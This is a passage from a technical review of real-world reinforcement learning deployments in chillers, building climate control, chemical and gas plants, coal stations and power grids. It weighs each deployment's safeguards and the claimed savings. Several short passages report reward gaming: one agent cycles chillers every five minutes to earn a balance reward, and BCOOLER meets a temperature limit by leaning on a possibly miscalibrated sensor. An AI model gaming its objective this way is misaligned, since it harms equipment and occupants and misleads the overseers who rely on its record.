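Comparing constraints with the old rules is a good way to find limits that are too strict, but a poor way to find missing ones. A missing limit does no harm until the search finds a command that the limit would have ruled out, and then somebody has to notice. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), who include several of BCOOLER's developers, ran into this problem in a simulated plant, as they report in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted an agent to divide the work evenly between two chillers, so they rewarded it for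 balanced running times. One agent earned the reward by switching chillers on and off every five minutes, which would damage real machines. It scored higher than the agent they preferred, which ran each chiller for a few hours at a time and used 10% less energy.

Wong and colleagues tried penalizing frequent switching, but the agents then had difficulty learning anything useful. Using two learned agents worked better. One decides which chillers run, then gives control to the other for up to four hours to adjust temperatures. On the real plants, the two-hour rule and the hand-written rules for the number of chillers limited switching.

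Control passed automatically from BCOOLER to the old rules when BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or produced no command. If people switched BCOOLER off because its recommendations made them uncomfortable, Trane had to switch it back on by hand. Chervonyi and colleagues built a similar penalty into a simulator. Breaking a hard limit ends the run, so the agent earns no further reward, while breaking a soft limit only reduces the reward.

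Other live systems switch between RL and the old rules automatically. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network in a research factory in Germany. Its automation restores the old rules when the temperature in the middle of a storage tank leaves its permitted range, which is 45 to 85°C during production. RL resumes as soon as the temperature is back in range. This wastes less time than waiting for an operator, but a manual switch gives somebody a reason to find out what happened. With automatic switching, the same policy may push the tank out of range again an hour later.

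Luo and colleagues do not report how often BCOOLER was removed from control, or how they counted the hours after a removal. This could affect the reported savings as well as the safety record. If removals tended to happen when the plant was hard to run, the hours left in BCOOLER's record would be the easier ones, and sorting them by temperature and load would correct for only part of the difference.

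### A model that ignored its own commands

The filter works only if the networks can predict how a command will change the measurements. Early versions couldn't, because the team had less than a year of logs from the old rules. Those rules always responded to the same situation in the same way and left many settings unchanged throughout, so a network could predict the logs well from the weather, the load and the other readings without using the commands.

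Such a network is useless as a safety check, because if it predicts the same water temperature for all 100,000 candidates, the filter will either pass them all or discard them all. The usual test of a model, its average error on recorded data, doesn't reveal the problem, because the predictions are accurate as long as the system still follows the old rules.

The team therefore tested the networks on cause and effect. With help from cooling experts, it collected a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce. For example, at a load of 200 tons, two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons two use less. Engineers took a recorded situation, changed only the number of chillers, and checked whether the predicted power changed in the right direction and by about the right amount. The average error over all such tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

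To pass these tests, the team reduced the inputs and divided the network into parts, so that each group of predictions used only relevant readings and commands. The team accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. Even then, the model did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. Lazic and colleagues had similarly learned more from random steps than from logs of steady operation.

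Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, found that a model of hotel cooling got cause and effect backward for some units. The existing controller opens a valve when a room is hot, so open valves went with hot rooms in the logs, and the model reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's actual cooling effect. Such a model is worse than one that ignores commands, because a controller that relied on it might close the valve to cool the room. Their own controller has run only in shadow mode, so the error did not affect guests. Ali and colleagues have since dropped that model, and one of their tests now checks whether large departures from the existing controller's commands go in the physically correct direction.

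### A 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit

The sensors also caused problems. Some got stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or reported physically implausible readings. Others used different units from the constants in the constraints, so a temperature in Fahrenheit could be compared with a limit in Celsius. The team could detect many such faults automatically, but a sensor that is wrong by two degrees is harder to catch because its readings look normal.

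One constraint required the chilled water supplied to the building to be no warmer than 45°F, as measured by a master sensor. Each chiller used its own sensor to hold its water at the setpoint. At one point a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water that the master sensor measured as 43°F. Warmer water generally takes less energy to produce. BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the master sensor's reading up to the 45°F limit.

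Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that BCOOLER discovered by learning to correct for a miscalibrated sensor. They are right if the master sensor was accurate, because a 45°F setpoint would then have made the water 2°F colder than necessary, and BCOOLER eliminated that waste. But the readings would have been the same if the chiller's sensor was accurate and the master sensor read 2°F too low. In that case the water was at 47°F, two degrees over the limit, and a 45°F setpoint would have kept it within the limit. Each sensor could also have been off by one degree. Luo and colleagues point out that even two perfectly calibrated sensors may differ a little, because they measure the water in slightly different places.

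BCOOLER could not distinguish between these cases using only the two readings. It had learned how the setpoint affects the master sensor's reading, which was enough to satisfy the constraint as written. The uncertainty margin would not have helped, because ten networks trained on a steady two-degree difference will make similar predictions. The plant also used the master sensor to check for violations, so its records would have shown none in either case.

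Before BCOOLER adjusted for the difference between the two sensors, each gave some protection against the other's errors. The chiller controlled its water temperature using its own sensor, and the master sensor provided a separate check. BCOOLER then raised the setpoint until the master sensor read exactly 45°F, which made the water temperature depend on the master sensor alone. If a technician later corrects the chiller's sensor to agree with the master, a chiller still set to 47°F will produce water that both sensors measure as 47°F, which violates the constraint until BCOOLER adapts or loses control.

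A difference of two degrees in water temperature may not matter much in a shopping center, but in buildings where it does, an engineer can add an action constraint that caps the chiller's setpoint at 45°F. With both limits, the water will be too warm only if both sensors read low. The cap wastes some energy if the master sensor was right, so it may be cheaper to have someone check with a calibrated thermometer whenever two sensors that should agree differ by more than a degree.

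## Did learned climate control keep building occupants comfortable?

Learned controllers have usually kept rooms close to the temperatures their designers chose, but few trials have revealed much about how occupants felt. The 45°F limit in the Trane trials applied to water in a pipe, but the controllers in this section set the temperature of offices and homes, so engineers had to express comfort as a number the controllers could use.

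### Turning comfort into a number

The simplest comfort constraint is a temperature band. In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) aimed to keep an office between 22 and 24°C. Engineers can score a controller in *degree-hours*, the number of degrees outside the band multiplied by the hours spent there. Half a degree too warm for four hours counts as two degree-hours, the same as two degrees too warm for one hour, though most people would probably mind the second more.

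A band ignores everything except air temperature. The *predicted mean vote*, developed by the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger, also accounts for radiant heat, humidity, air speed, clothing and physical activity. It estimates how a large group of people would rate a room on average, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). A second formula converts the vote V into the *predicted percentage of dissatisfied* (PPD):

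$$\text{PPD}=100-95\,e^{-(0.03353V^4+0.2179V^2)}$$

The predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) is 5% even when the predicted mean vote is zero, or neutral, because some people will be uncomfortable in any room. A vote of +0.5 or −0.5 gives a PPD of about 10%, which practitioners usually accept. Engineers rarely know what occupants are wearing or doing, so they assume typical values. If they fix every input except air temperature, PPD adds no information beyond the temperature reading.

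Carbon dioxide limits protect air quality. People exhale the gas, so a high concentration means a room is getting too little fresh air for the number of people in it. Without a limit, a controller could save energy by closing the vents on a very hot or cold day. A carbon dioxide limit is an observation constraint. An action constraint, such as keeping the outdoor-air damper at least 10% open, is simpler. Software can guarantee the damper position, but 10% may be too little for a crowded room.

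In Silvestri and colleagues' study, the comfort term applied only during scheduled occupancy, from 7:00 to 21:00, Monday to Saturday, so it did not protect anyone who came in on a Sunday. The office had presence sensors, but its users had different habits, so the team chose fixed hours that were slightly longer than usual.

### The price of a degree

Silvestri and colleagues put the band into the reward, which the policy received every five minutes:

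$$r=-\theta\,(2.1\,E+d^2)$$

Here E is the cooling energy in kilowatt-hours, d is the number of degrees outside the band during working hours, and θ is a scaling factor. Being one degree outside the band is penalized as much as using 0.48 kWh. Because the penalty grows with the square of d, two degrees are penalized as much as 1.9 kWh, but a fifth of a degree only as much as 0.02 kWh. Training with this penalty therefore does little to keep the temperature away from the edge of the band.

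When the penalty is proportional to the discomfort, a small change in its weight can have a large effect. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers in a house in Indiana. Their winter data suggest that keeping the house one degree warmer took about 5 kWh a day, or 75 cents at their electricity price of $0.15 per kWh.

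Suppose the controller in that house is penalized 2 cents per degree-hour of cold. Keeping the house one degree too cold all day adds a 48-cent penalty but saves 75 cents of energy, so the controller lets the house cool until it reaches a hard limit. At 4 cents per degree-hour, the penalty is 96 cents, and the controller keeps the house warm. The house used about 51 kWh on a day when it was 0°C outside, so each degree given up would look like a 10% energy saving.

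*Towards Optimal District Heating Temperature Control in China with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that agents held rooms at the lowest temperature available when an energy cost was added to their reward. The ordinary controller could have done the same with a lower target temperature. A reported energy saving therefore means little without the corresponding indoor temperatures.

### An office and a conference room

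Zhang and Lam describe one of the first long trials in a working office in *Practical implementation and evaluation of deep reinforcement learning control* (2018). They calibrated a physical model of the radiant heating system against building data, trained a policy in that model, and then used it to control the real system for three months. Heating demand was 16.6 to 18.2% lower than under the old rules. Occupants could send their temperature preferences to the controller through a phone app, but few did, so the app data gave only weak evidence of their comfort.

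Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020), in *Gnu-RL*, trained a controller without building a simulator. Its policy solves a small MPC problem, using a learned model of the room and cost weights that engineers set by hand. The policy first learns from old logs to imitate the existing controller, then keeps adjusting after it takes over. It controlled the airflow to one conference room for three weeks, cutting cooling demand by 16.7% and keeping the room closer to its setpoint than the existing controller had. The saving is therefore unlikely to have come from letting the room get warm, though the evidence covers only one room for a short time.

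### A month in an Indiana house

Chen and Bergés also worked on the Indiana trial. The team planned to use Gnu-RL, but found it unworkable in the house and modified it heavily. The modified controller also learns its cost weights. The house is a 208 m² detached home from the 1920s, with a heat pump and electric backup heating. For a month in early 2025, the controller chose the thermostat setting every hour while the house was occupied. The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to 6:00 and 20°C the rest of the time.

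Mulayim and colleagues compared it with an MPC controller and with ordinary thermostat control, both of which had run in the same house two winters earlier:

| | Thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

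For the first adjustment, the team fitted a line to each controller's daily energy use against outdoor temperature. For the second, they used the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature, which excludes savings from keeping the house cooler. This reduced the estimated RL saving from 20.9% (95% CI 2.6 to 38.4%) to 8.0% (95% CI 4.1 to 11.9%). Neither comparison showed a significant difference between RL and MPC.

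Some of the cooling may have been harmless, because the thermostat had kept the house slightly warmer than the 19.5°C average in the occupants' schedule. But the RL controller kept it more than a degree below that average.

The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the month of RL control. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become quite cold. The other two came in mid-February, when both the setpoint and the room were at 18°C. According to Mulayim and colleagues, 18°C matched the occupants' stated preference at the time. If so, the occupants were uncomfortable even though the controller was doing what they had asked for. The team doesn't say how many complaints there were under the other two controllers, so it's hard to tell whether three is unusual.

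Mulayim and colleagues attribute the low temperatures on cold days to the weight on discomfort in the reward. But they set that weight at $3 per degree-hour, so keeping the house one degree too cold for a day would incur a $72 penalty and save about 75 cents of electricity. A controller that followed the reward would almost never do that.

A better explanation is that the controller planned with a simpler internal cost function, and this reward only guided the updates to that function, which took place every night after the first day. The internal weight on temperature was close to zero after the imitation phase. It rose quickly on the first day, then slowly, and was still changing when the trial ended. For at least part of the month, the controller was probably optimizing for something quite different from this reward. The thermostat added to the problem because it used its own sensor in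 a different place and often stopped the heating before the house was as warm as the controller had planned.

The controller's model of the house also went wrong, and by the end it implied that sunlight cooled the house. Its training logs came mostly from periods with a constant setpoint, so they contained little information about how the house warms and cools. BCOOLER's developers had a similar problem with logs from the old rules.

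A simple safety layer blocked any setpoint below 17°C. This protected the house from dangerous cold but could not ensure comfort, because the occupants wanted 20°C for most of the day. Failures in outside services or sensors interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total.

Mulayim and colleagues estimate that RL would need about six days of engineering in another house, compared with nine for MPC. Even one day could cost over $1,000, as much as either controller would save a typical home in several years.

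### Switzerland's NEST building

NEST is a research building near Zurich where people live and work, run by the Swiss materials institute Empa. In the summer of 2023, Silvestri and colleagues tested their policy there in a 22.94 m² office used by one or two people. The policy controlled a valve that sends cold water through the ceiling. They had trained it in a simple thermal model fitted to data from the previous summer.

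Silvestri and colleagues compared the learned policy with the office's old control rules, which they had improved to cool the room before people arrived and shut off on Sundays. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and sunshine, they found that the learned policy reduced temperature violations by 68% with about the same energy use. In simulation, it had also cut energy use by 15 to 50% compared with three sets of rules. In the real office, the benefit was mainly comfort as measured by temperature, and the team reports no survey of the occupants.

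The policy kept the room close to 24°C, the warm edge of the band. On three hot days in August, the temperature rose about half a degree above the band toward the end of the working day, even with the valve almost fully open. A controller that cooled the room further in the morning might have avoided some of this, but it would have used more energy, and the squared penalty for half a degree is small. The fall in violations suggests that the policy controlled the temperature near the edge of the band better than the rules did, but someone who prefers 23°C would not have benefited much.

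When the connection failed, the building automatically returned to its default controller. Silvestri and colleagues excluded days with more than about two and a half hours of lost connection, and such days became more common late in the trial. Excluding them makes the comparison between controllers fairer, but the results then omit days when occupants still had to work in the office.

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, later tested heating control in the same office, with a temperature band of 21 to 23°C. The policy first imitated the existing rules, then learned in the real room. They report 40% less energy use than two rule-based controllers, with fewer temperature violations. But the comparison relied on a digital twin of the office, so error in the twin could account for part of the 40%.

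Researchers have also tested RL in the NEST homes. Mulayim and colleagues list a five-day trial that saved 27% and a 30-day trial that saved 26 to 32% without loss of comfort, both against measured baselines. They found only 43 days of published RL experiments in residential buildings before the Indiana trial, including the 35 days from these two trials.

Google's smart-buildings work has been more cautious. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) provides a simulator for training and comparing controllers, on the grounds that learning from scratch in a real building is "inefficient, dangerous and impractical". In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025) tested standard RL algorithms in the simulator, because its first presentation had lacked comprehensive results. These tests were simulated,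 so there were no occupants to ask about comfort. The Indiana and NEST teams reduced the danger of learning in a real building by starting from imitation, although the cold second day in Indiana suggests that imitation is not always enough.

### Amazon's 10,000 rooftop units

Amazon has the largest deployment by far, but its policy only recommends settings. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that covers more than 10,000 rooftop air conditioners at over 200 sites. Each has an economizer, a damper that brings in outside air when this takes less energy than cooling the air already in the building. Every hour, the policy recommends two thresholds: the highest outdoor temperature and heat content (which includes humidity) at which the damper should open fully.

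Cui and colleagues report no comfort measurements. The comfort risk is fairly low because the policy does not choose the temperature of the air sent into the building. Its model assumes that this air is always 55°F, with mechanical cooling making up whatever the outside air can't provide. The temperature threshold must be between 40 and 75°F, and the damper stays at least 10% open for fresh air.

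Amazon's researchers acknowledge that the task doesn't strictly need RL, because each hour's decision can be optimized independently. They use it partly because it would suit later versions with changing electricity prices. The published 5% saving comes from one month of historical data for a single unit, and Amazon withheld the live results. The company estimated that the system would save more than $250,000 a year, or roughly $25 per unit, and cost up to $50,000 a year to run.

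Operators review the recommendations on a web page and enter them by hand. Amazon had not automated this step because operators did not yet trust the algorithm, and because software with access to the thresholds would also have had access to settings that could shut a unit down. Hourly recommendations for 10,000 units add up to 240,000 a day, so operators could have entered only a small fraction of them. Cui and colleagues do not report how many they entered.

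## Has reinforcement learning run chemical plants and power stations?

RL has controlled small parts of a chemical plant and a gas plant. In the best-documented power-station project, it only advised the operators. The chemical and gas plants both use an algorithm from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and most of the public evidence about them comes from the company and its customers.

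### Two valves on a distillation column

The chemical plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan. It belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by heating a mixture and separating substances that boil at different temperatures. The boiling points are close together, so small disturbances matter. If the liquid level in the column fluctuates, the butadiene may be less pure. The column can run on free waste heat or on steam, which costs money, and a sudden rain shower can disturb the column.

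Two valves are critical. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explain that they had tried and failed to automate them with the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the plant's ordinary control loops, and with advanced process control, a family of model-based methods that includes MPC. Operators therefore set both valves by hand. The learned policy now sends the valve positions directly, whereas the policy in the Trane trials was supervisory.

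### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and first presented it in 2018, using a simulated vinyl acetate plant. The company's announcements only outline the method, but each part of its name refers to a known technique.

*Dynamic policy programming* improves the policy gradually. Each update looks for a policy that maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from the previous policy:

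$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a_t in state s_t, and π_old is that probability under the previous policy. A small η makes the penalty large, which limits how much each update changes the policy, so a few misleading trials can't overturn what it has already learned.

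*Kernel* methods estimate the value of an action by comparing the current sensor readings with earlier ones, which helps when there are many sensors. *Factorial* means that the algorithm handles each valve separately instead of evaluating every combination. Ten valves with five positions each have nearly 10 million combinations but only 50 individual positions. Handling valves separately matters much less when there are only two, as at Yokkaichi.

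The penalty limits how much the policy changes in one training update. None of this is a safety constraint, because a small update can still produce a policy that opens a valve too far.

The policy seems to have learned the column's requirements mainly through the reward. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute calls reward design the key to RL and recommends building knowledge of process control into the reward. Yokogawa does not give the reward's formula. The product had to meet the plant's standards for shipment, and the staff say the policy works within 5% of the target liquid level. They hope to reduce this to about 2%. They don't say how often the level leaves the 5% range, or whether this triggers any response.

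Both requirements are observation constraints. If they were only terms in the reward, the policy could let the level get slightly worse to use less steam.

### From a simulator to routine use

The project began in August 2020. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it. They then checked the policy's behavior against past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. Next they gave it live readings and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its commands. Operators also entered the valve positions it chose by hand before the software gained direct control.

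The policy then controlled the valves for 35 consecutive days (840 hours) in a supervised trial from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Yokogawa reports that everything the column produced met the standards and that the trial needed "basically, no human intervention", only monitoring. A member of the plant's staff remembers several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Apparently nobody stopped it, since Yokogawa counts the 840 hours as continuous.

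The plant kept its interlocks, emergency shutdown system and fire protection system. These exist to prevent accidents and would not normally stop the column from wasting steam or producing impure butadiene, so the policy and the people watching it had to do that.

The team also had a plan for AI malfunctions, which the staff describe as stopping the AI and returning to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, that presumably means manual control by an experienced operator, because the DCS had never been able to automate them. This fallback is sensible in the first year, when the operators have just handed over the job, but it may be worse after ten years, when some of them have retired and the others have had little practice. ENEOS Materials gives the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for wanting the AI.

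After a maintenance shutdown, the policy resumed control and ran for most of another year. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it in March 2023, which moved the column from a supervised trial to routine operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified. The company's later account, however, describes a modified version of the model, "with even higher stability", entering service in April 2022 after the shutdown. The original model might have coped with the modified plant, but by this account most of the year's evidence comes from the modified version.

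### What the 40% saving compares

Yokogawa says that the policy cut steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote limits the comparison to steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant's total steam use did not necessarily fall by 40%. In the announcement, Yokogawa does not give any quantity of steam, identify the period of manual operation it used for comparison, or say whether it adjusted for weather and production.

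Manual control is also an easier baseline to beat than MPC. According to the plant's staff, a person can't operate both valves at the same time. An operator with other work to do may also use extra steam as a margin for the next disturbance. An MPC controller could adjust both valves together as often as the policy does.

The plant's failed attempts at automation are some evidence that RL did what conventional methods couldn't. But Yokogawa doesn't describe those attempts in any detail, and the RL project had a year and a half, funding from the Japanese government and a purpose-built simulator. MPC designed with the same simulator might have achieved much of the saving, but Yokogawa doesn't report testing this. The 40% is therefore a measure of the benefit of automating the valves, and it is unclear how much of that benefit required RL.

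### Several policies at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had put several coordinated FKDPP policies, which it calls AI agents, into operation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They work in the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulfide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it.

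The safeguards resembled those at Yokkaichi. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes a detailed simulator in which engineers trained the policies and tested how they handled disturbances and operating limits. Yokogawa then introduced the policies one subsection of the unit at a time and connected them to the existing control system, leaving the interlocks intact. Somebody had to model the plant to build the simulator, and the policy can learn the simulator's mistakes. Engineer Live's statement that FKDPP needs no predefined model is therefore true only in a narrow sense, of the learning algorithm itself.

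Preliminary results show 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. Engineer Live gives no baseline, test period or correction for changes in the incoming gas, and it doesn't report how clean the treated gas was. A controller can save amine by removing less hydrogen sulfide. The plant's gas specification should limit how far this goes, but without purity figures, readers can't tell how much of the saving came from running closer to that limit.

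### A standard function

Yokogawa has since started to build AI control into its main product, CENTUM, the distributed control system used at both plants. When it launched version 7.01 in June 2025, it named FKDPP as the AI that could eventually take over from operators, but most of the new features were for security, connectivity and engineering (Yokogawa, 2025).

Yokogawa announced in a Japanese press release of November 17, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), that CENTUM version 7.02 would include AI functions as standard from November 19. The English headline on Yokogawa's *Recent News* page calls these functions "AI Control and AI Estimation". The Japanese title describes the system as equipped with AI estimation but only as supporting AI control, perhaps because a customer still has to supply a trained policy.

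Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that a policy trained with FKDPP runs inside the same controllers that execute the plant's ordinary loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. AI agents write the site's articles, and no person reviews them before publication. If the report is correct, the policy would keep working when a connection to outside software fails.

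Yokogawa has deployed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but that number is a poor guide to how many plant operators will let a learned policy control their valves, because each process still needs a simulator, a suitable reward and a period of checking. At Yokkaichi, this work took a year and a half, including the 35-day trial.

### Learning to burn coal from old records

Some of the researchers who later used offline RL to cool server rooms had already tried it on coal-fired power stations. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system installed at four large stations in China. In such a station, mills grind coal to powder, blowers push it into a furnace through 20 to 48 openings, and the heat makes steam for a turbine. Modern units already achieve a combustion efficiency of 90 to 94%, and raising it further means coordinating 70 to 100 controls. Because a bad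 experiment on a live furnace could be disastrous, the team trained the system on one to two years of operating records.

Zhan and colleagues wrote the problem as a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(0.8\,E_t+0.2\,N_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i\alpha_i\,c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le l$$

E_t is combustion efficiency, and N_t is the reduction in nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants. Each c_i is a penalty for breaking one limit, such as those on the furnace's internal pressure, its temperatures or the power it has to generate. Experts set the weights α_i, and l is the threshold.

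This constraint holds only on average, and it combines all the limits into one budget. With equal weights, a policy that collects 5 units of cost from pressure and 5 from temperature is as acceptable as one that collects all 10 from pressure. A plant engineer would probably disagree, because the pressure inside the furnace has to stay below that of the surrounding air to keep hot gas from escaping.

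The training method learns a penalty multiplier, as constrained training usually does, and uses separate neural networks to predict future reward and future cost. It trains two networks for the reward and takes the lower prediction, to avoid being too optimistic. Zhan and colleagues did not do the same for the cost, because a lower cost prediction is more optimistic.

### A simulator with limited trust

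The records contained only what the operators had done, so the team trained a simulator to predict the effects of other actions. The simulator was a neural network with separate parts for grinding, burning and steam, connected in the order of the physical process. It predicted the records much more accurately than four standard forecasting methods. That is encouraging, but the published accuracy figures would not show whether the simulator had the fault found in early versions of BCOOLER's model, whose predictions took no account of the commands it was given.

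Zhan and colleagues did not fully trust the simulator either, and they used two checks during training. The first adds a little random noise to the inputs and measures how much the predictions change. If they change a lot, the training process discards the simulated step. The second estimates how common similar situations are in the real records. If that estimate, p, falls below a threshold l_p, the process reduces the reward:

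$$\hat r\leftarrow\frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,(l_p-p)}$$

With κ set to 5, the value used in the team's benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The policy can still learn an unusual strategy, but only if the predicted benefit is large. The formula changes only the reward, so if the simulator underestimates the cost of an unfamiliar action, the constraint will use that underestimate.

### One-hour tests in the control room

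DeepThermal showed the operators the current and recommended values for each furnace control, with the larger differences marked in red or yellow, and the operators made the adjustments themselves. It therefore belongs in the *advice to operators* stage, although Zhan and colleagues describe it as deployed for "mission-critical control tasks". The operators could ignore any recommendation that looked dangerous, a safeguard that the constrained objective did not provide.

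The published tests took place at two of the four stations and lasted between one and about two hours:

| Station | Power output | Largest rise in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 percentage points |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 |

Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percentage point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. That assumes the gain lasts all year, which the tests can't establish. They compare the highest efficiency reached with the efficiency at the start. Even if efficiency only fluctuated around a constant level, its highest value over an hour would usually be above its first. The operators may also have paid closer attention than usual, and the tests included no period in which they tried to improve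 combustion without the recommendations.

Other measurements suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. In the 200-megawatt test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, which means less heat was escaping up the chimney. In the 300-megawatt test, the unburned carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38%. Nitrogen oxides stayed roughly level in most tests and fell in one, so the efficiency gains don't seem to have increased pollution.

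There is less evidence that the systems stayed within their constraints. Zhan and colleagues say that all four stations operated safely and that the systems passed acceptance checks by industry experts, but they do not report how often a reading broke a limit or how often operators rejected a recommendation. They measured constraint satisfaction only on a simulated running robot, which kept its total torque cost below each of the three limits they tried.

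## Has reinforcement learning controlled live power grids?

Published work on RL for power grids has relied almost entirely on simulated grids and recorded data. None of the transmission projects described below has published evidence of closed-loop control, in which equipment carries out the policy's commands and the policy then responds to the results. In 2026, a Chinese utility reported that a learned agent had sent commands to lines and hydropower units, but this was on a local distribution grid, which carries power at lower voltages than a transmission grid.

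### Two control tasks and one rule

*Voltage control* keeps the voltage at each bus (a connection point in the network) within a band, for example 5% either side of its nominal value, or 209 to 231 kilovolts on a 220-kilovolt grid. Low voltage can spread until part of the grid collapses, and high voltage can damage equipment. Operators can change the voltage setpoints of generators, adjust transformers, or switch capacitors, which raise the voltage nearby.

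*Topology control* reroutes power so that no line overheats. Electricity divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, so one line can be overloaded while another has spare capacity. Switches inside substations determine which lines connect to each other, and changing these connections shifts power between lines without the need to pay any power station to change its output. Choosing the connections is difficult because there are so many options. If a substation can attach each of six lines to either of two busbars (the conductors that join them), it has 32 distinct arrangements. The arrangements of ten such substations can be combined in about a million billion ways.

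Under the *N−1 rule*, a grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two identical lines supply a town and each can carry 100 megawatts. Operators can send only 100 megawatts in total, because if one line fails, the other has to carry everything. The rule is harder to enforce than an ordinary observation constraint because every reading can be within its limits while the grid violates the rule. A controller therefore has to predict what would happen after each possible failure.

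### Grid Mind and its easy test

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grid Mind, a voltage controller funded by China's State Grid Corporation. The agent trained on a standard simulated grid with 14 buses and five generators. In each training case, software set random loads and calculated the voltages, and the agent changed the generators' setpoints until every voltage was between 0.95 and 1.05. Voltages outside the band earned a negative reward, with a large penalty below 0.8 or above 1.25. The software divided the total reward by the number of actions, which encouraged the agent to fix a problem in one step.

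In the slides for *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), each of five generators has five possible setpoints. The agent chooses from 120 actions, the number of ways to assign each generator a different setpoint, rather than from all 3,125 combinations. The slides also report that performance got worse as the number of actions grew, which is a problem for a method meant for real grids with hundreds of generators.

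Diao and colleagues then took one of four lines out of service in each case. After several hundred training cases, the agent could usually correct the voltages with a single action. It also did well on 10,000 new cases, apart from one where it took a random exploratory action and needed several more actions to recover. The exploration rate was 0.1%, but on a live grid even one such action could be unacceptable.

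The 14-bus test was easier than it looked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) points out that the voltage was never too low in these cases. Even with every load at 120% of normal, the lowest voltage was about 1.01. The violations were all high voltages, because three generators started above 1.05. The agent learned two sets of setpoints that worked for every scenario, so a two-row table could have done the same job.

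Shi and Wang then tested agents on a simulated 200-bus grid in Illinois, including random line failures. Members of the group later questioned whether the task needed RL. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a controller by imitation to map grid conditions directly to effective actions, and report that it generalized well after much less training.

All of this work is at the *simulator* stage. Under Grid Mind's design, human operators would verify each action before carrying it out, so even a deployed version would at first have only advised them.

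### Six weeks of data from Jiangsu

The developers then connected a new agent to a real control center. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the prototype, which they installed at State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. Every five minutes, the prototype received a snapshot of the grid from the operators' monitoring software. It covered the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants.

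The agent observed the voltages and the power flow on each line, then chose one voltage setpoint for each plant. Its goal was to reduce the energy lost as heat in the lines by at least 0.5%, while keeping voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 and every line within its rating. The published reward is:

$$r=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{O}{10}-\dfrac{U}{100} & \text{if any voltage or line limit is broken}\\[4pt] 50-1000\,\Delta L & \text{if losses fall}\\ -100 & \text{if losses rise by 2\% or more}\\ -1-50\,\Delta L & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

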